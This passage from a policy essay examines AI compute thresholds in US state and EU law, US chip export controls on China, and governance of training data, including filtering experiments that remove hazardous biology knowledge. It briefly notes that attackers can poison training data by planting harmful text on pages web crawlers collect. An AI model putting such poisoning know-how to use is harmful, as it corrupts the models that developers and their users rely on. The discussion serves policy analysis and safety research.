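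By early 2025 the objection had become more specific. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that nearly every major AI regulation assumed progress came from ever larger pretraining runs, just as that assumption was failing. Leading laboratories were reportedly disappointed with their latest big runs and were turning to models that reason for longer. Caputo uses "pretraining frontier" to mean the most that pretraining alone can achieve with current resources. If the leading laboratories got stuck there, more companies could catch up, and each might try a different way of going further. Regulators could then no longer rely on watching a few known firms and waiting for their next big model.

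Ord works out what this could do to a threshold. A rough rule from earlier research is that each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that gets 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with

10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 FLOP,

or nearly 10²⁷. It would be legally invisible in all the jurisdictions in the table while performing like a model well above every line.

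The calculation assumes that the model can make use of so much extra inference, and Ord notes that many methods stop helping long before that. The benefit also depends on how easy the answers are to check. It is easy to check whether an attack on a computer system works, so a small model with a huge inference budget might become dangerous at hacking. Testing a pathogen design requires a laboratory, so extra inference probably helps less there.

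Adding inference to the legal total would be complicated because training compute is a fixed property of a model, while inference compute depends on who is using the model and for what. The same copy of Beam could be below the threshold when drafting a letter and above it when working for a week on a hard problem. Ord suggests keeping the threshold at 10²⁶ and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. Since laboratories now train many models that way, the lower threshold would in practice become the main one, and it would cover Beam and other models from much smaller developers.

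Later events supported the central part of both papers, as reinforcement learning and inference became major sources of progress. Heim and Koessler had expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, but OpenAI released o1 within months of their paper, and two years later Beam's reinforcement learning was using more chip time than its pretraining. Caputo's point that the law regulates "models" while the danger may come from "systems" also looks stronger now that 10,000 agents running on one OpenAI model have solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

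The prediction that training would stop growing was less accurate. Ord considered a future in which pretraining stayed at about GPT-4's level, and Caputo thought it might already be reaching its limits. Grok 4 took about 25 times as much training compute as GPT-4. Total training compute therefore kept growing, but some of the increase went into later training, so pretraining may not have kept its earlier pace. The frontier has also opened up less than Caputo expected, since a few companies still control most of the largest clusters. For now, a threshold on total training compute still identifies the leading developers, but it is much worse at identifying everything that could be dangerous.

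Ord also predicted that outsiders would know less about the best models, because laboratories could use inference to improve them internally before releasing anything. OpenAI had not released the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof when it announced the result. California partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. Those summaries are confidential, so the state may learn of a dangerous model without the public knowing.

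### Combined triggers and developer tests

SB 1047 would have applied only to training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. The cost test was meant to spare small companies, but it would have made the law's coverage depend on the developer's cost estimate. A run of 10²⁶ operations would have been exempt at Heim and Koessler's prices, which put it at $70 million, but covered on the assumptions behind the treaty table, which put it at $500 million. Because computing keeps getting cheaper, $100 million would also buy a larger run each year, so the law would gradually have covered fewer models.

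The revenue tests in the current state laws are easier to apply but less closely tied to danger. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report Governor Newsom had requested after the veto, advised against general tests based on a developer's size because DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, had built a highly influential model, while a huge firm in another industry might only be experimenting with AI. SB 53 adopted key elements of their report but still included a revenue test. According to the California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers raised it from $100 million to $500 million, among other changes, to address opponents' concerns.

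Adding a revenue test to the compute threshold avoids burdening firms that are only experimenting. But a laboratory with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell could train one of the world's most capable models and have only the lighter duties. New York's original law would have covered this laboratory, since it defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment replaced that test with California's and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Matching rules are convenient for companies that operate in both states, but the old test was a better guide to who was building frontier models. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act,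 a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would also set duties in tiers by developer size.

### Better measures and moving lines

Bommasani and colleagues suggest choosing a measure that matches the purpose of the rule. A law against misuse could use tests of dangerous abilities, and a law about dependence on AI could count users. They see promise in both but note that experts don't yet agree on which tests to trust, and that the developer of an open model may not know how many people use it. Hooker would combine several measures into an index of risk. An index would miss fewer capable small models than a compute threshold would, but most of its parts would be unknown until after training, too late to require precautions during the run. Bommasani and colleagues conclude, much as Heim and Koessler do, that compute should not be used alone and may work best as a first filter.

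Hooker would also replace the fixed threshold with a percentile of the models released each year. Heim and Koessler mention a similar option, a threshold that stays a factor of ten below the largest known run. If the largest run has passed 10²⁷ FLOP, as the trend suggests, that threshold would now be about 10²⁶, the same as in the three states. A moving threshold keeps the number of regulated companies manageable. But a model can drop out of regulation just because someone else trained a bigger one, even though the older model is no safer than before.

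The remaining option is for officials to revise the threshold regularly. The European Commission can amend its threshold through its own legal act. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can enact them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust a definition by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power. The Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify it, two considerations that favour compute thresholds over tests of a model's abilities.

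The department will also find good reasons to move the threshold in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because smaller training runs now produce models that once needed 10²⁶ FLOP. Reasons to raise it include cheaper chips, which let more small companies cross it, and any evidence that models just above it are harmless. Bommasani and colleagues want officials to be able to replace the metric as well as the number, which would help if inference or synthetic data came to matter more than anything counted under current laws.

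## Chip export controls and the contest between the United States and China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 to hold back Chinese developers. A compute threshold in California does not apply to a laboratory in Hangzhou that does no business in the state. The export controls are the most forceful use of compute governance so far, and they have been in place long enough to provide some evidence about whether this kind of governance works.

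### Four premises

The case for the controls depends on four claims: compute determines who leads in AI, the lead matters for security, the United States can withhold chips, and the benefits of withholding them outweigh the harms.

The first claim has been made from the start. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says the controls' first aim is to "choke off China's access to the future of AI". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) called an edge in advanced chips "absolutely essential" to American leadership. Scaling laws support the weaker claim that, if two developers use the same methods, the one with more compute builds the better model. Chinese laboratories can look for better methods, and they can learn many American ones from published papers.

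The second claim has a narrow version and a broad one. In the narrow version, the Chinese military must not benefit from American chips. But specialised military systems may need little compute, as Sastry and colleagues noted, so a few hundred smuggled chips could be enough for some. In the broad version, the country with the best general-purpose AI gains an advantage in nearly everything, including further AI research. Export controls suit the broad version better because they can reduce a country's total compute but can't reliably stop any one project. Another argument for a lead is safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leading team can take precautions in proportion to its lead without falling behind, though a real laboratory need not use its lead that way.

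The third claim is true of factories, because nearly all the companies in the concentrated supply chain are in the United States or in places that cooperate with it. It is much harder to find out where a chip goes after its first sale, or who is using it over the internet.

Rhodium Group's *All In*, a commentary on the October 2023 rules, describes the controls as a bet by Washington that reluctant companies and allies would eventually comply, that time was on its side even as China tried to replace American technology, and that diplomacy could contain the retaliation. American chipmakers lose sales that would help to pay for their next designs, and Chinese customers spend the money on Chinese chips instead. These losses and gains have no common unit, which may be why successive governments have reached such different conclusions.

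### How the rules measure a chip

The American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits.

The bit length matters because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying each speed by its bit length gives about 15,830 in both cases, so a manufacturer cannot lower a chip's rating by quoting a different format. The rules count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as datasheets do. They ignore the doubled speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. Using the sparse speed would give the H200 a TPP of about 31,700.

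The first rule, in October 2022, covered chips that both reached 4,800 on this scale and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the H800, which could calculate as fast as its best chip at the time, the H100, but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia could sell it to China. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that the rule's designers put too much weight on connection speed, which manufacturers could understate or leave adjustable after sale. It also concludes that the designers underestimated how far a developer could get with many weaker chips, though it calls this approach radically inefficient.

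In October 2023 the government dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance per square millimetre, so that chipmakers could not avoid the limits by dividing a design into smaller chips. Nvidia then made the H20, with a TPP just below one of the new limits. The H20 has 15% of the H200's TPP but more than 80% of its memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory. Bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed when a model generates an answer, so the H20 was quite useful for inference despite its low TPP.

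| Chip | TPP | Treatment for sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | Licence required since October 2022 |
| Nvidia H800 | about 15,830 | No licence required until October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | No licence required until April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,830 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| Nvidia GB300 | at least 36,000 | Presumption of denial |

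The Biden administration's last and most ambitious export control rule was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The AI Diffusion Rule extended chip licensing and added a control on the learned weights of certain advanced closed models. It would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. Small buyers outside China and other embargoed countries each had an annual exemption of 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance), according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. This is equivalent to about 1,700 H200 chips. Industry and allied governments objected to the rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

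### Selling the H200

In January 2026 the US government loosened the controls. Until then, its default was to refuse licences to sell H200s to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case whether to license chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within both limits, and Nvidia lists its bandwidth as 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X is only just within them. The bandwidth limit covers the H20's strength in memory bandwidth, which a rule based on TPP alone had missed.

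The seller must show that exports won't delay any American customer's order, and its shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half its shipments of that chip within the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The volume limit is weaker than it looks, because Nvidia may sell more H200s to China if American customers buy more of them.

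Oddly, the rule also allows case-by-case review if a Chinese company wants H200s in China, but the same company still faces a presumption of denial if it wants them for a data centre in another country.

By 11 May 2026 the government had approved the sale of 879,868 of these chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures in Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Tencent's share was 150,000, Alibaba's 75,000 and Baidu's 43,000. The Defense Department has identified all three as having ties to the Chinese military. If Tencent received all 150,000 chips and ran them at 30% of peak speed, it would need about 130 days to match the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4.

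However, approved chips are not necessarily delivered. Nvidia described its shipments as "limited" and said in November that it had stopped them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* holds that H200 sales would help China develop better frontier models by giving it high-end chips it could not otherwise get. This is surely right about chips that reach China. Whether the sales have had much effect so far depends on how many chips were delivered, and neither company has published those figures.

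### Renting 758 chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could often legally rent chips they could not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security took the position in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That position made sense when few people rented computing power that mattered to national security. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlytek, a Chinese speech-technology company, used cloud providers to access Nvidia's A100 chips after it could no longer buy them.

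A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. In H200s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

At 30% of peak speed, 758 H200s would take about 170 days to complete a pretraining run the size of Beam's and about 70 years to complete one the size of Grok 4's. Without a licence, Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough compute abroad to serve customers or train a modest model, but not enough to train a frontier model.

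The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to share resources and operate as one. A company that rented 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites might stay within the law. It could not easily use them for one large training run, but it could use them for inference, where each copy of a model runs separately. The rule can therefore miss large-scale inference, as the training thresholds do.

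Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also adds a licence requirement for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that chips will be passed on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are also exempt, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The same rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

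The US government currently regulates the supply of chips to a data centre, but not the rental of computing time on them. A supplier who doesn't know that the data centre has a Chinese customer doesn't need a licence because of that customer. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

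### The Nvidia affair and the bills in Congress

The November rule appeared a few days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over an affair he admitted having with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, of diverting restricted Nvidia chips to China. They also suspect Alice Huang of spying for China. Beijing denies this, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November, apparently at President Trump's urging (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Trump said the attorney general had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Jensen Huang. The Justice Department's criminal investigation involving Megaspeed continues.

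The affair also exposed a division inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict exports to Megaspeed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the remote-access rule. It is very unusual for an agency to announce that others wrote its rule. Bessent then said that sales of older chips to China needed no further restriction.

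Many in Congress disagree. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) lists four bills that lawmakers were urging their colleagues to pass in the week Huang resigned. Work on the bills had begun months earlier, but the scandal won them more support. All four were still pending when Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes an advocate of tighter rules who saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of measures would pass. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which included three of the four bills.

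| Bill | What it would do | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months and give Congress power over exports | In the House defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Make companies track advanced chips to prevent smuggling | In the House defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China | In the House defence bill, in a softer form |
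| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department control the rental of chips | Passed the House in January |

The defence bill would separately make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). That would make it harder for a later administration to drop the November policy. Passage looked likely but not certain. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure from the previous defence bill.

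The Chip Security Act would address the weakest part of the system, knowing where chips are. The AI Overwatch Act would mostly write existing practice into law, since the government already refuses Blackwell sales to China by default. The act's ban would not cover the H200.

### How far behind China is

At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. AI has been improving quickly, so even a seven-month gap matters. If METR's time horizons double every four months, a model seven months behind can handle tasks less than a third as long as the leading model can. The estimate covers only public models, and the leading American laboratories have stronger ones they haven't released.

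A rough calculation suggests that even a severe shortage of chips would put a country less than a year behind, so such a short lag does not prove that the controls have failed, though some people take it as proof. Suppose that the compute used in the largest training runs quadruples each year and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, the rates given earlier. The frontier then advances as if compute grew twelvefold each year. A country with the same methods but a tenth of the chips would be about 11 months behind, the time that tenfold growth takes, as long as the shortage stayed proportionally the same and the methods kept spreading. A seven-month lag corresponds to a gap of about a factor of four in chips.

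The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost exactly as much as Beam's pretraining nearly two years later, and the model performed close to the best American ones of its day. This impressive engineering shows that a skilled team can do a lot with a small cluster, but DeepSeek used chips that the first rule had failed to cover. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was.

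Chinese companies now make the best open-weight models, so a shortage of chips has not stopped them from building good ones. But their efficiency doesn't show that chips are unimportant, because better methods also help developers who have more chips.

China's chips have advanced faster than the designers of the controls expected. In September 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, although the 2022 rules aimed to hold China at 14 or 16 nanometres. (Smaller numbers mean denser and more efficient chips.) However, making a phone chip is easier than making AI chips by the million. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The American government later approved sales of more than four times that many H200-class chips to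 companies with Chinese ties.

The behaviour of Chinese buyers may be better evidence of China's need for American chips than any estimate of its factories' output. Nvidia and AMD applied to sell them over 3.4 million chips. Sellers may inflate requests that they expect officials to cut, but they would be unlikely to apply on this scale if Chinese chips were a full substitute. Reuters reported that after Huang's resignation, Chinese AI companies hurried to rent Nvidia capacity abroad before Washington could close off access, which suggests that they could not easily do without it.

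### The missing comparison

All this suggests that Chinese laboratories want more American chips than they can get. It does not show how large an effect the controls have had, because that depends on how far behind China would have been without them.

A seven-month lag is consistent with very different effects of the export controls. Without them, China might have drawn level by buying every chip it wanted. They may instead have made almost no difference, because American laboratories started earlier, had more money and would have led by seven months anyway. Scarcity may even have forced Chinese engineers to find efficient methods sooner than they would have otherwise.

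The timing of the rule changes allows a partial test of the controls' effect. If the effect is strong, the gap should have widened some time after October 2023, when the government closed the H800 loophole, and it should shrink if large deliveries of H200s ever reach China. But chips remain useful for years, so a laboratory can keep training on what it bought before a ban. Smuggling, rental and distillation from American models have also changed over the same period. If an H200 rented for far more in China than in Malaysia, the controls would clearly be making compute scarce, but the price difference would not show how much better Chinese models would be with cheaper chips.

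Claims that the controls have harmed the United States face the same problem. Huawei's progress would count against the controls only if China would otherwise have invested less in its own chips. The controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, but Beijing had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before 2022.

### Whether to call it a race

Officials and companies usually describe the rivalry as a race that one country will win. The press release on the November rule renamed the controlled hardware "super intelligence" chips. The race language is a poor guide to policy, because people have used it to justify opposite measures. In 2023 it was a reason to keep advanced chips from China, but in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority" as a reason to allow some of them to be exported there.

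The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry's power, and an essay in the *Cairo Review*, a journal of global affairs, object to describing AI as a race between the United States and China. They argue that this framing serves the industry or is self-fulfilling. There is plenty to support the first charge, because a laboratory that can present its data centres as national defence can use that argument against anyone who wants to regulate or tax them. But companies in the industry have different interests. American laboratories gain when their Chinese rivals are short of chips, and the January rule gives American customers priority. Nvidia, the country's most important chipmaker, loses sales and has lobbied against the controls. The November rule and the pending bills would both cost it money, so talk of a race does not simply produce whatever policies companies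 ask for.

The criticism that belief in a race is self-fulfilling fits the stag hunt, a game in which each side holds back only if it expects the other to. If Washington treats every Chinese data centre as a bid for supremacy, Beijing has reason to build more, which Washington will then take as confirmation. Export controls add to this cycle, because a country that has lost access to foreign chips is likely to conclude that it needs its own. China's official policy also puts great weight on applying AI widely across its economy, which suggests that the two governments may not be pursuing the same goal. Still, the rivalry might not disappear if people described it differently, because the two countries have military reasons to distrust each other that are much older than large language models.

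*The Compute Coalition*, from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, takes the other side, arguing that democracies must build their own computing power because withholding chips can only slow a rival down. Democracies that don't build enough may end up depending on someone else's, and a country with no data centres has little say over how anyone uses them. The argument about dependence is persuasive, and it doesn't require anyone to believe in a decisive victory. It fits poorly with parts of current policy, though. The November rule makes it harder to ship chips to Brazil and Indonesia, large democracies that a coalition might hope to recruit.

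The two sides of this debate differ most over the purpose of a US lead in AI. People who think China would never accept a verifiable limit on AI want the largest lead possible and see each shipment of H200 chips to China as a loss. Those who think an agreement is possible have to worry that the controls are making one harder to enforce. Inspectors could track new chips because so few factories make them. If the controls push China into building a complete supply chain of its own, a future treaty would have to cover factories that the United States and its allies do not control.

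## Governing the data that models learn from

Apart from the revoked American threshold for biological models, the compute rules apply equally to a model trained on poetry and one trained on virology. Gupta and colleagues think this is a serious mistake. They argue that lawmakers cannot agree on what a frontier model is, that a model's size does not determine what it can do, and that danger arises only when someone combines a model with particular data for a particular purpose.

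### Unstable definitions and small models

Gupta and colleagues compare seven policy papers, bills and laws that single out "foundation", "frontier", "dual-use" or "general purpose" models. One gives no compute figure, and the rest use 10²⁵ FLOP, 10²⁶ FLOP or both. Only two mention parameters, with cut-offs of 1 billion and 10 billion. Four refer to "large" amounts of data without giving a figure.

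This complaint is somewhat weaker than it was in 2024, because California, New York and Illinois now use the same compute threshold. Europe's threshold still differs, but a company can look up both numbers. Rules about data would also need definitions. Gupta and colleagues would start with categories that existing law covers, such as personal information, classified documents and child sexual abuse material. It is much harder to define which biology papers are too dangerous for a model to learn from.

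The paper's main evidence on size is a comparison of two systems that pick out objects in images. The model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 and the other scored 73.4, based on how closely the area each model marks overlaps with the correct one. The gap is 8.3 points, or 11.3% of the lower score. A figure caption gives the gap as 9.4 points, which conflicts with the text but doesn't change the ranking.

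They also argue that better methods soon make any compute figure out of date. In less than a year, researchers raised accuracy on ImageNet, a test of labelling photographs, from 81.8% to 84.4% while cutting the compute required by 42%, from 17.6 to 10.2 billion operations. These figures are almost certainly the number of operations needed to label one image. They cannot be training totals, because a single H200 chip could perform 17.6 billion operations in about 20 microseconds. Legal thresholds count training compute, so the comparison supports the argument only indirectly. A model that needs fewer operations per image usually needs fewer to train as well.

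The image comparison is too narrow to settle how much size matters in general, but one dangerous specialised model that a size-based rule did not cover could be enough to cause harm. Models that work with proteins or DNA are the most plausible candidates. The broader claim that size is a red herring fits badly with what Gupta and colleagues propose later in the paper. They expect every kind of output to have a minimum model size, below which a model cannot learn to produce it fluently. They suggest that better data helps more than a bigger model only above that size. This position is easier to defend, but it means that size still matters.

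The benchmarks also compare models that differ in design, size and training data at once. A fairer test of whether data determines capability would be to train identical models on different data, as researchers did in the filtering experiments of 2025 and 2026.

### Retrieval and derivation

Gupta and colleagues suggest that a model with trillions of parameters might never be able to reason about chemical weapons if it were trained only on Shakespeare. They distinguish two ways a model that has relevant data could become dangerous.

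Retrieval means returning information that is already in the data. The model may have memorised it in training, or a user may have supplied it in a document or a connected database. Adding harmless text does not reliably make a harmful item less likely to be retrieved, because models are more likely to memorise unusual or repeated items than average ones.

Derivation means combining pieces of information to infer something that none of them contains. Given introductory physics and chemistry textbooks, a model might work out how to build a toy rocket. It might also write code to exploit a software flaw from a description of that flaw.

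Data governance works much better for information that models retrieve than for information they derive. An inspector can find out whether a phone number is real and whether it was in the training data, and a developer can delete it. But if a model could work out how to build a rocket by combining two textbooks, nobody would delete both textbooks to prevent it. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues thought it unclear how far models could go in deriving new information. Since then, AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem. As models get better at derivation, banning specific documents from the training data provides less protection.

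The paper rests on two assumptions, and Gupta and colleagues want their analysis revisited if either fails. One is that powerful models cannot reason without having memorised some data. This still holds, since leading models start with pretraining on human text. But much of Beam's training was reinforcement learning, so an inspector who read all of its pretraining text would miss much of what shaped the model.

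The other assumption is that "dataset distillation", which reduces the number of examples a model needs to learn from, remains far off. This is different from training one model on another's outputs, which is also called distillation. If a few pages could teach a model a dangerous skill, controlling datasets would be nearly hopeless.

### Fifteen mechanisms

Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, turn the general idea into specific policies. Most earlier data law protects privacy, copyright or equal treatment, whereas their approach, "frontier data governance", aims to stop models from acquiring dangerous capabilities. They list 15 mechanisms, although their introduction mentions 16. Ten already exist in some form, and they consider the other five underexplored. Several would bind more than one group, and the table lists each under the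 group that would do the most to carry it out.

| Who would have to act | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Data producers | Canary tokens; publishing more material that encourages good behaviour |
| Data aggregators | Naming the sources of scraped data; recruiting volunteers to label data as safe |
| Data vendors | Checking customers' identities; restricting access to dangerous datasets |
| Model developers | Filtering datasets; reporting them; securing them; proving which data they used; limiting who can fine-tune a model; auditing the documents a model looks up; screening inputs and outputs; watermarking outputs |
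| Regulators | Extending privacy law to synthetic data |

A canary token is a random string that a publisher puts in a page containing dangerous information. The publisher would register the string with a regulator, who would privately tell developers to search their training data for it and drop any document that contained it. Computers can do this very quickly because they are searching for an exact string. The tokens would help honest developers avoid material they don't want, but a dishonest developer could delete the string and keep the page, and might even use the list of tokens to find more dangerous pages.

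Mandatory reporting would require developers and data vendors to show their datasets to a government auditor. For Beam, that would mean trillions of tokens, so the auditor would need software to do most of the reading. To spare small companies, Hausenloy and colleagues would apply the rule only above some threshold for spending on frontier training. A rule about data may still need a measure of cost or compute to determine who must follow it.

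An auditor would also need to know that the developer had handed over all the training data. Proof-of-training-data methods, which are still experimental, try to verify that a model was trained on the declared dataset. Without them, an auditor might never find out that the developer had left out a small hazardous collection.

"Know your customer" rules, like those in banking, would require data vendors to verify and record who buys large or sensitive datasets. They would not affect anyone who collects free data from the web. Security rules would require developers to protect their datasets as they already protect model weights, because someone who stole a dataset could use it to build a similar model.

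Hausenloy and colleagues would first introduce canary tokens, to learn how much unauthorised use there is, and then add reporting and identity checks. They would make filtering and security mandatory only if the earlier steps proved insufficient. This order starts with the cheapest measures but postpones filtering, which has by far the most experimental evidence.

### Data compared with chips

Hausenloy and colleagues admit that data is difficult to govern. Regulators can detect, count and withhold chips, and only a few companies make them. By contrast, any number of developers can use the same dataset at once, and anyone can copy it at almost no cost. Once a dataset is online, it is hard to keep from people who want it. Data is also easy to hide. Reflection needed 6,144 chips to train on the 13.7 trillion unique tokens in Beam's pretraining collection, but at roughly four bytes per token,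 those tokens would fit on two or three large hard drives.

Attackers can also tamper with training data by planting harmful text on pages that web crawlers are likely to collect. Filtering might catch some of this text, but a developer that relies on the open web cannot control what people publish there.

Precision is a clear advantage of governing data. A limit on chips slows vaccine research as well as weapons research, while a filter can target one subject and leave most others alone. Filtering can also affect models far too small to reach any compute threshold. Some data is still under its owners' control. For example, a laboratory that has just produced a hazardous result can decide who sees it, though restricting access becomes much harder after publication.

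Hausenloy and colleagues also see data scarcity as an opportunity, because if developers run out of public text, whoever controls the remaining good data could slow the growth of AI. But scarcity encourages developers to produce synthetic data, which they can do in secret on their own computers. An unregulated model could write the hazardous material that a regulated developer had removed. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that synthetic data could eventually undermine much of their scheme, so they call for international coordination.

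### How filtering works

In a filtering experiment, researchers train one model on a full dataset and an otherwise identical model on the same dataset with certain material removed. They compare the two models on hazardous and ordinary subjects.

In the best-known experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They first had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons. A program then flagged every training document containing at least two of the terms. They removed all flagged documents, 8.4% of the total, from the main training stage. For the last 50 billion tokens, they tried a strict version, which again removed everything flagged, and a milder one, which put back the documents that a small classifier labelled harmless. The filtering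 took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. The standard test was easy to game, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. In a harder version, where the model had to rate each answer separately, the filtered models scored at about the level of chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. Adding false documents about the hazardous subjects gave no clear further benefit, and fine-tuning on them often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous test.

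Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a smaller effect that month, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, and accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they measure accuracy above chance, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Accuracy on harmless tests did not fall significantly. The unfiltered model already scored close to chance, so its accuracy could not fall far, and the experiment provides little evidence about how filtering would affect a much more capable model.

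In tests by Chen and colleagues, the classifier that best recognised artificial examples of harmful text was a large model that followed written instructions. When they added it to the filter for real training data, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than it would have with no filter. They suspect that the artificial examples were too unlike real web pages. If a law required filtering, an auditor who checked only a filter's accuracy on sample documents could approve one that did not work.

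Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026) showed that developers can remove individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. An article about farming may contain one useful sentence about disease, but a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. Models can learn from such fragments, as GPT-2 did when it picked up some French from phrases quoted in English pages. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities.

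The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the largest model did no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. Encouragingly, both methods became more effective as the models grew, but Beam is nearly 300 times larger than the largest model tested.

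They also addressed the common worry that a model trained without data on a subject would be unable to recognise which questions about it to refuse. After the same refusal training, models trained on token-filtered data refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model. Models trained on document-filtered data did much worse, and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

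### How easily someone can undo it

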